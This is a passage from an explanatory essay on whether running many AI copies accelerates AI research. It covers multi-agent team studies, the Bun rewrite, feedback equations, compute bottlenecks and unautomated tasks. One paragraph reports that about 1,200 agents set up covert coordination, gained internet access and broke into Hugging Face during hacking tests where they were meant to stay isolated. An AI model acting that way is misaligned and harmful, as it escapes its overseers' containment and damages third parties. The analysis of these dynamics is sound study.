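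Because the budgets were equal, the study tested whether dividing a fixed amount of computing among several agents works better than giving it all to one, which is close to the choice between more copies and faster ones. Under Jones's formula with λ below 1, the single agent should never do worse than the team, but it did much worse on financial analysis. A likely reason is that a language model works less well as its record fills with material from many sources, while each agent in a team starts with a short record of its own. A single fast copy could get much of the same benefit by doing the parts one after another and starting each with a fresh record. The result is therefore evidence for dividing up a task, but not for having several copies work on the parts at the same time.

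Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. A good score leaves less room for improvement, while coordination takes as much effort as before. Better models could still benefit from teams, because they can be given harder tasks, on which their scores would again be low. The threshold is only approximate, since one kind of team improved on a single agent's 63% score in the office tasks.

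In the study, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' records, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. The design also put independent teams at a disadvantage, because nobody compared their answers or chose the best.

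Coordination also meant that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. By one measure, 41% to 50% of their work overlapped.

The researchers also fitted a formula to predict a team's performance, but it is weak evidence for a scaling law of copies. It explained about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, while a much simpler version, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The number of agents had no clear effect of its own. The full formula was more useful for choosing how to organise a task, and correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing. Kim and colleagues add that earlier research had proposed that performance follows an S-shaped curve as teams grow, but that other researchers found no universal pattern.

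*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger teams of agents that built web applications. As the team grew, each agent at first used fewer tokens because it had less of the work to do. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose, because coordination added more tokens than dividing the work saved.

A simple calculation shows how fast the number of tokens used for coordination could grow. It assumes that building the application takes a fixed number of tokens and that each pair of agents uses a fixed number more to stay consistent. If tokens per agent are lowest at eight agents, coordination at that size uses 0.9 times as many tokens as the work itself. With 16 agents it would use almost four times as many, and with 64 agents 63 times as many, so nearly all the team's tokens would go to coordination. The study measured token use, though,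 so eight agents is not necessarily the team size that finishes soonest or builds the best application.

A much larger group of agents coordinated without being asked to. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate hacking tests in 2026 and meant them to work in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of copies can therefore communicate even without software designed for it. Nobody ran the same tests with 100 agents, so it is unclear how much the other 1,100 added.

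### The port of Bun

The clearest success for a large team of copies is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In July 2026, Bun's co-founder Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, described how he had used Claude to rewrite its 535,496 lines of code. The project took one engineer 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are automated procedures that start and direct many copies.

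According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner made four separate versions of the code and had 16 copies of Claude work on each, 64 in all. He barred them from running slow commands, including Rust's standard build tool. Two reviews checked every change for faults. The copies finished a first draft in about two days, but none of it compiled, meaning the computer could not yet turn it into a working program. Claude then went through the code one unit at a time and fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours.

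Anthropic says that rewriting a large product in a new language used to take years, but that individual developers there moved ten other code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within a month. Anthropic sells the model, so it has an interest in publicising successes, and it does not compare them with projects that failed.

Amdahl's law still applies to Bun. The 64 copies wrote the draft in about two of the 11 days. If unlimited copies had cut those two days to nothing and nothing else had changed, the project would have taken nine days, making it 1.2 times faster. Other stages used many copies too, so the whole job could have sped up by more than that. But Sumner says he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, looking for mistakes in their output and changing the instructions (quoted in Willison, 2026). With a single engineer doing this, more copies would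 also have produced more output for him to check.

A port is unusually easy to divide. The old program defined what each part should do and how the parts fit together, so the copies had few design decisions to agree on. Bun also had a test suite with a million checks, which worked whatever language the program was written in. *The Novelty Bottleneck* proposes that the new part of a task acts as the sequential share in Amdahl's law, because someone has to work it out before others can build on it. On that view, porting Bun is close to the best case for a large group of copies, and designing something new would gain less.

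### Copies compared with human teams

Copies avoid several problems that limit human teams. A new employee needs months to learn a project, but Trammell notes that a new copy can start with the same parameters and background documents as its colleagues. Copies can share code and experimental records in a form the others can use immediately. They are also unlikely to leave and found a competitor. Trammell therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers will cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, but will not remove the limit.

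The penalty measured for humans may not apply to copies. A commenter on *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* doubts that AI researchers should be modeled as separate people, and suggests that giving every existing researcher a very capable assistant differs from adding researchers. The assistant would make each person more productive without adding a colleague to consult, so the effect would be closer to speeding up researchers than to adding more of them.

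Future copies might have better ways to communicate than text. One prediction in the online discussion of the Epoch AI article is that models with lasting memories that can exchange their internal states directly would overcome most of the coordination problem. If that happened, the main limit would be experiments whose steps have to run in order.

The main disadvantage of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell observes that even if every instance of Claude Fable 5 were as intelligent as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared mistakes also reduce the value of numbers when copies pool their judgement. If n copies each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

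n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred copies are worth about nine independent ones and a million are worth ten.

The same problem affects reviewing, because two copies checking a third may overlook an error for the same reason the third made it. On Bun, the million checks in the test suite provided evidence that did not depend on Claude's judgement, but copies choosing a research direction or writing a legal strategy would have nothing similar.

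Developers can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions, combining models from several companies, or training some copies further on different material. Trammell expects that AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can alter a neural network much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. But copies that have learned different things no longer share all their parameters and background, so they may need to explain more to one another.

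## Whether copies can increase their own number by research

Copies that can do AI research could increase their own number. If they find a way to run the same model on half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the larger group can look for further savings. This requires the system to match skilled people only at AI research, not at every kind of cognitive work.

Copies can increase their number fastest by improving software. A developer can start using a more efficient system almost at once, but more or better chips require factories and buildings that take years to complete. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. They say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

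Ord regards models of this "labour explosion" as something of a lower bound, because the copies could also work on making a more intelligent model, and presumably would whenever that achieved more. Having many copies may achieve little if each one is weak. Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world.

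### The feedback equation

Recent models of the loop adapt Charles Jones's equation for economic growth:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute can do, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. E is research effort, and λ is the parallelisation penalty. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out. If β is 0, a research group of fixed size doubles efficiency at regular intervals. If β is 1, each doubling takes the group twice as long as the one before.

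While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once copies do all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because the research gets harder. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β.

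Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency, and if r is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies efficiency by only 1.4.

### What the estimates of r measure

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The lower end of the 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is just above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

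These figures come from comparing the growth in research effort with the average rate at which earlier studies had found software efficiency improving. The number of papers published in each field each year served as a stand-in for research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative effort doubled twice, for example, r would be 1.5.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, the average across these three fields, where the average β is 1.01. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic and explain that the data are too limited to estimate the two exponents separately. A single average growth rate can at best determine their ratio. A λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505 gives the same r and would fit a steady trend just as well, so the 1.40 is poor evidence that researchers make one another more productive.

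The ratio is also uncertain because the number of papers is a rough measure of research effort. Modern language models, for instance, use residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, but a count of language papers leaves that research out. The effect on r depends on whether the uncounted research grew faster or slower than the counted research. If it grew more slowly, total effort doubled fewer times than the number of papers did, and the true r is higher.

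Ho and Whitfill therefore tried another measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, while the combined research inputs doubled about 1.7 times. That puts r just below 1, about half the highest estimate based on papers. So the prediction that the loop will accelerate or slow down can depend on whether research input is measured by papers or by one company's resources. If research also needs compute for experiments, one simple correction divides every estimate by three, putting them all below 1.

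### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would accelerate if the averaged exponents were right and nothing else slowed it. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so they used that as the first doubling time. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first four doublings therefore take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the growth rate has risen more than tenfold, and progress that would take a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

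The result depends on the separate exponents as well as on r. In the table, the first doubling always takes 4.5 months, and only λ and β vary.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 17 months |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.4 | 13% shorter | 25 months | 32 months |
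| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | the same | 3.4 years | never |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 23% longer | 9 years | never |

With the same r but a more conventional λ, reaching the tenfold pace takes almost twice as long. The bottom row shows that the copies would still multiply with an r below 1. They would achieve the nine doublings that allow 512 times as many copies on the same chips, but this would take about nine years, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

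The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace, which human researchers still largely set, and leaves out any immediate jump when millions of copies take over from thousands of people.

#### Why the true figure may differ

The most serious doubt that Chan and colleagues raise is that the estimates come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Some software improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, greatly outperforms older designs when trained with a lot of compute, but only slightly when trained with little. Some of the historical gains attributed to software may therefore have depended on growing compute. In the loop, the stock of chips stays fixed, so r would be lower than the historical estimates.

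Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = T × min(A, T)

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the system's capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until the developer gets more compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, a brilliant automated research team with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress.

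The estimates also measure training efficiency, the compute needed to create a model of a given ability, whereas the number of copies depends on inference efficiency, the compute needed to run it. Chan and colleagues do not know whether research brings similar returns in both. Better training yields a more capable system, and they have to assume that greater capability translates into a proportionally larger number of effective researchers, which they acknowledge is questionable.

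Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better software for using tools. If some problems need exceptional talent, a more capable researcher may also be worth more than the assumed proportionality would imply.

The value of r must eventually fall below 1, whatever it is today, because efficiency cannot improve forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that 6 to 16 tenfold gains remain after AI takes over the research. For running copies, the upper part of that range looks impossible at GPT-5's scale. Such a model uses at least 100 billion FLOP per token, so about 11 tenfold gains would reduce it to a single FLOP. But the nine doublings in the 17-month example amount to fewer than three tenfold gains, well short of even the lowest limit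 of six.

### The time a round takes

The doubling times in the 17-month example shrink so fast that they add up to less than 19 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present pace. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. People usually assume that efficiency would approach a ceiling first, but he shows that it would not become infinite even without one.

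The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, AI systems improve in rounds. Someone has to design a change, test it and put it into use before the improved system can work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number can fit before any given date. Each round brings a finite improvement, so efficiency on that date must also be finite, no matter how large the improvements become.

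Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published a simple model in 1985 that helps show the effect of a minimum time per doubling. In Ord's retelling, computing speed doubles every two years until AI systems take over the research. These systems run on the computers they improve, so after the first doubling they think twice as fast. They finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. The table adds a version in which no doubling can take less than three months.

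| Speed reached | Length of the round, no minimum | Total time | Length of the round, three-month minimum | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| × 4 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| × 8 | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| × 16 | 3 | 45 | 3 | 45 |
| × 32 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 3 | 48 |
| × 64 | 0.75 | 47.25 | 3 | 51 |
| Infinite | | 48 | | never |

After four years, the computers are infinitely fast in the original model and 32 times as fast in the version with a minimum. The minimum makes growth exponential instead of ever-accelerating, but speed is still rising 16-fold every year by then, compared with 1.4-fold at the start. Real chip improvements would be slower than in either version, since they have needed more and more labour and money to sustain.

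Solomonoff's researchers become faster, whereas the copies in a labour explosion become more numerous. Adding copies shortens only the parts of a round that the copies can divide among themselves. It does not by itself shorten a training run on the same chips.

Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their 17-month example, the last four doublings together take about three months. If every round needed a new three-month training run, a single round would have to achieve all four doublings to keep that pace, making the software 16 times as efficient. Ord's argument does not rule out such a leap, but it would be far larger than any gain the equation requires at the start, when one doubling takes longer than a training run.

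Rounds might also get shorter. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so developers might keep speeding them up as research advances. Chan and colleagues add that a developer could improve the same model repeatedly after its main training run, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord expects training times to reach a limit that further research cannot lower.

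The number of copies could increase without any new training. A better program for running an existing model can be used as soon as someone has tested it. But gains of this kind may run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already achieves 50% of the chips' potential, so that even perfect code would only double the output. They also consider a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, reducing the compute for the improvable one to zero would also only double the number of copies. Ord makes a similar point about an AI system that rewrites the software around its model. Each round might take seconds, but he thinks the gains would be very unlikely to continue for long if the model stayed the same.

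Ord finds it plausible that efficiency would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over and the rounds become shorter. Once the rounds can get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, and it would finally slow as efficiency approaches its ceiling. A constant tenfold speed-up would already fit a decade of progress into each year, so people could struggle to keep up even without an infinite rise.

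Epoch AI notes that an r above 1 may also not be enough for acceleration, because a limit on parallel work would add another condition. Ord warns that returns measured over a limited period can show only whether the loop is accelerating now. They can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on the whole curve.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The estimates of r concern a future in which copies do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the partial automation of 2026 was already enough for AI progress to keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

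r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. If copies did all the research and their effort grew in proportion to efficiency, the product of the last two factors would be 1, leaving the earlier condition that r must exceed 1.

They set r to 1, because software efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Past models suggest that raising the index by one point takes roughly 15% more efficiency. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if that extra point brings at least 15% more research effort. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to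 sustain the loop.

The real gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it rests on the engineers' own impressions. Speeding up human tasks by some factor also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because labour is only one of the inputs.

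They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI systems went from being of doubtful use to doing much of the coding, so the latest models may add more per point. Chan and colleagues likewise judge that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. That share doesn't measure how much more research gets done as a result.

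The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from 1.5-fold a year, for the main training of small models, to tenfold a year, for all stages of development combined. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs still grow threefold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The loop would then already sustain itself if the engineers' fourfold figure were accurate. If efficiency has been improving more slowly than threefold a year, or research inputs have been growing faster than that, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

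The loop could also accelerate without making AI better at most work. It needs only the abilities that help improve algorithms, a field where results are relatively easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think these narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. Copies might then multiply rapidly and become excellent at optimising software while improving slowly at tasks such as giving legal advice.

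Better measurements would require data that only the AI companies have. To calculate both the growth in research inputs and the contribution of the copies, Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much companies spend on running AI for research, but they found almost no public data on this. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

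## Experiments and unautomated tasks that hold back extra copies

The feedback equation has only one input, research effort, which grows with the number of copies. AI research also needs experiments, which use scarce chips, and people to do any tasks the copies can't. If either runs short, extra copies may add little. A shortage of experiments would hold back even a system that could do all cognitive work, whereas unautomated tasks hold back only a system that can do just part of it.

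### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a pizzeria has one oven. A second cook helps if the oven often stands empty, but a tenth adds almost nothing because the oven is already full. Cooks and ovens are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. Firewood and electric heating, by contrast, are substitutes, because a household with plenty of wood can switch off its heaters.

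Economists measure this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a buyer who wants the most output for the money uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. Two inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

For AI research, let T be the amount of thinking and C the compute available for experiments, both relative to today. If the two matter equally at present, the standard formula for the pace of progress is

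pace = [½ · T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the exponent on T is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. If compute stays at today's level, the pace therefore cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times today's, whether the thinking comes from more copies or faster ones.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
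| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | no limit |

The rows differ by little more than a factor of two with ten times the thinking, but by a factor of more than 100,000 with a million times as much. Small experiments with slightly larger research teams would therefore reveal little about what millions of copies could do.

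Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a shortage of compute could stop the feedback loop early. It knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and equipment in American manufacturing. At about that value, unlimited thinking would speed up progress less than sixfold. Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration needs a σ of at least 0.77.

### Opposite answers from the same data

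Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the compute used for research and the price of renting it. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wanted to do, which let them estimate σ from how the mix changed as relative prices changed.

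The first version of the estimate treats research compute as the input and gives a σ of 2.58. If chips became ten times cheaper relative to staff, a company with that σ would use about 380 times as much compute per employee. With a σ that high, the copies' thinking could largely make up for a fixed stock of chips.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, so a company that trains bigger models may also need bigger experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

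The results conflict because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth of what it was and the largest training runs use 1,000 times as much compute. A full-scale experiment then costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that wages stay the same and compute's share of the research budget rises from 50% to 80%.

Two analysts can draw opposite conclusions from the same company's spending, depending on how they measure compute. One counts units of compute, sees that their price fell while their share of the budget rose, and concludes that the company replaced people with chips, so the two are substitutes. An analyst who counts frontier experiments would see that they took a larger share of the budget even though each became much more expensive, and would conclude that the company could not use people instead, so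 the two are complements.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. They have better data for the first, but they point out in favour of the second that the estimate changed completely when they took the size of training runs into account, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input.

The second estimate also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The constant ratio fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, so the estimate depends mainly on how headcounts changed. Those headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers.

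The first result also depends on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with another way of calculating the price of compute. A σ of 0.89 would technically make thinking and compute complements, which would put a ceiling on the pace of progress. But with equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's pace, so it would hardly matter for a long time.

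Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements become easier to find as software gets better. An r above 1, the condition from the feedback equation, would no longer be enough. If improvements did become easier to find, a fixed group of human researchers would make accelerating progress without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

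### Davidson's replies

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson lists many reasons to expect compute to matter less in AI research than machines do in factories. He presents the piece as a rough research note and says he may change his mind.

Several of Davidson's replies concern the economic estimates, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87 when converted to σ. These estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment varied only about twofold, so applying them to a workforce that grows a thousandfold is a very long extrapolation. They also describe what happens when a firm adds workers, not when its workers become more intelligent or think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as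 good as its best one.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested this is because firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new balance of inputs. A factory that suddenly had ten times as many workers would have no room for them, but its owners could redesign the work over several years. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks, such as by abandoning experiments at the first sign of failure or learning more from small ones.

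He also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If the copies make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both labor and experiments grow. One objection is that the largest models grow too. Chan and colleagues note that in Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms do not relieve the shortage, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for full training runs in the same proportion.

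Davidson replies that if frontier-sized experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer of these experiments, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence about progress on a fixed stock of chips, because some of that decade's improvements, such as the transformer, helped mainly because training runs were growing.

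The central disagreement is therefore how far small experiments can replace large ones, and scaling laws favour Davidson's side. Chan and colleagues cite the training curves as proof that developers can already extrapolate from very small models. Such extrapolation works for loss, but much less well for the specific abilities a new method might bring. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on compute mixed and say only more data can settle the question.

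Davidson gives more weight to another argument, that a low ceiling is implausible. With the same chips, unlimited researchers could optimise every piece of software, design far better experiments and invent whole new approaches. He therefore considers a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. He bases this on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, since nobody has observed a research group with unlimited thinking. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

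His most important reply is that AI can improve in several ways, and progress can continue if just one of them avoids the bottleneck. The usual formula assumes that the scarcest input limits all research. But if large experiments need too much compute, the copies could work on better software around an existing model, or on methods that developers can test at small scale. Such a route may run out of gains even though it needs little compute, as in Ord's example of an AI system rewriting the software around its model.

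Davidson concludes that σ for AI research most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite any shortage of compute, software improvements within a single year will be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He thinks the choice between 0.83 and 1 matters little early on. But at a thousand times today's amount of thinking, the table gives a tenfold speed-up for 0.83 and a 32-fold speed-up for 1. Millions of copies replacing a few thousand people would provide roughly that much thinking, before subtracting any loss from working in parallel.

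Outside AI research, the copies may be less able to economise on experiments. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

### The ceiling when people must do part of the work

Even with plenty of compute, copies that can do only some research tasks leave the rest to people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates how much this limits them. In his model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another. L people can do any of the tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. However many copies there are, the research they and the people can do together never exceeds what could be done by

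L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

people without AI. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another.

Suppose AI can do half the tasks and the number of copies is unlimited. All the people can move to the other half, which doubles the number of people on each remaining task. If the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions (σ = 0), research would double. This is the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law, with human tasks in place of sequential steps. If σ is higher, abundant work on the automated tasks partly compensates for the scarce human work. At σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the exponent 1/(1 − σ) is about 2.56, so the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about six times L.

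The table gives the ceiling for other shares, as a multiple of what the people could do alone. The last column applies his full formula to a workforce of 1,000 copies per person, each as productive as a person on the tasks it can do.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Unlimited copies, σ = 0 | Unlimited copies, σ = 0.61 | 1,000 copies per person, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 22 | 20 |
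| 90% | 10 | 370 | 210 |
| 99% | 100 | 130,000 | 960 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | 1,001 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a developer with 1,000 copies per person gains almost nothing from adding more. When AI can do 99% of them, the limit set by the remaining tasks is so high that only the number of copies matters, and when it can do all of them, there is no such limit.

Whether extra copies run into this limit therefore depends on what "human-level" means. The limit doesn't apply to a system that matches a skilled professional on every research task, but it does apply to one that reaches that level on only nine tasks in ten. The ceiling for the second system could be anywhere from ten to several hundred times what people can do without AI. Even a tenfold increase would be a dramatic change, but buying more chips to run copies could not raise the ceiling.

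The height of the ceiling is very uncertain because nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Tadepalli used a σ of 0.61, taken from GATE, Epoch AI's model of how automation affects the economy, and considered values from 0 to 0.83. Automating half the tasks would allow a sixfold increase if σ is 0.61 and a 59-fold increase if it is 0.83.

Tadepalli divides research into tasks because the usual models imply that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. For example, they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If the students cannot do one essential task at all, adding more students does not help.

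This objection is strongest against large numbers of weak copies and weaker once each copy matches a skilled professional. It still has some force then, because some research steps may need an exceptional person, not just a competent one. Those steps would count as unautomated even for a system that most employers would call human-level. Tadepalli's own model keeps part of the assumption he criticises, because it lets a large amount of adequate work replace a small amount of outstanding work within a single task. He thinks this is easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

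### Two conditions for the loop

The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so it does not necessarily stop the feedback loop. Tadepalli finds that progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. He defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do.

If only efficiency improves, there are more copies, but the tasks that still need humans limit progress. Improving only capability spreads the same number of copies over more tasks, leaving fewer for each. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and the lower of the two must be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

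To estimate capability, Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of that growth to software and the rest to increasing compute. He estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks, and found that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people. For efficiency, he combined four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling, and got about 2.5-fold a year. That is barely faster than the growth in research staff at the leading companies.

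These figures give returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. He then ran 200,000 simulations, varying each input over a range covering the published evidence.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli concludes that the usual constraint is the supply of AI work rather than the tasks left to people. He says the 49% depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. The four estimates of efficiency progress range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and this input accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

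The finding that capability is improving fast enough depends on measuring a task's difficulty only by how long it takes a person. By this measure, a system that can do two-day tasks can do any shorter task. But judging which research direction is promising may take an expert five minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which many research tasks lack. If the unautomated tasks are the ones without clear goals, a growing time horizon may remove them more slowly than estimated.

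His estimate of how much work lies in long tasks is also fragile, because only 15 of METR's timed tasks took people more than four hours. When he included tasks longer than one hour, the fit implied that each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. The capability return would then be about 1.4, not far above 1.

The model includes neither compute for experiments nor full automation, so the simulations cannot show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the loop, or what would happen once people had no tasks left. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, but they mention that GPT-6 currently fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

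### Evidence from software development

Software developers have used AI heavily enough for researchers to see which parts of the work limit its gains. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

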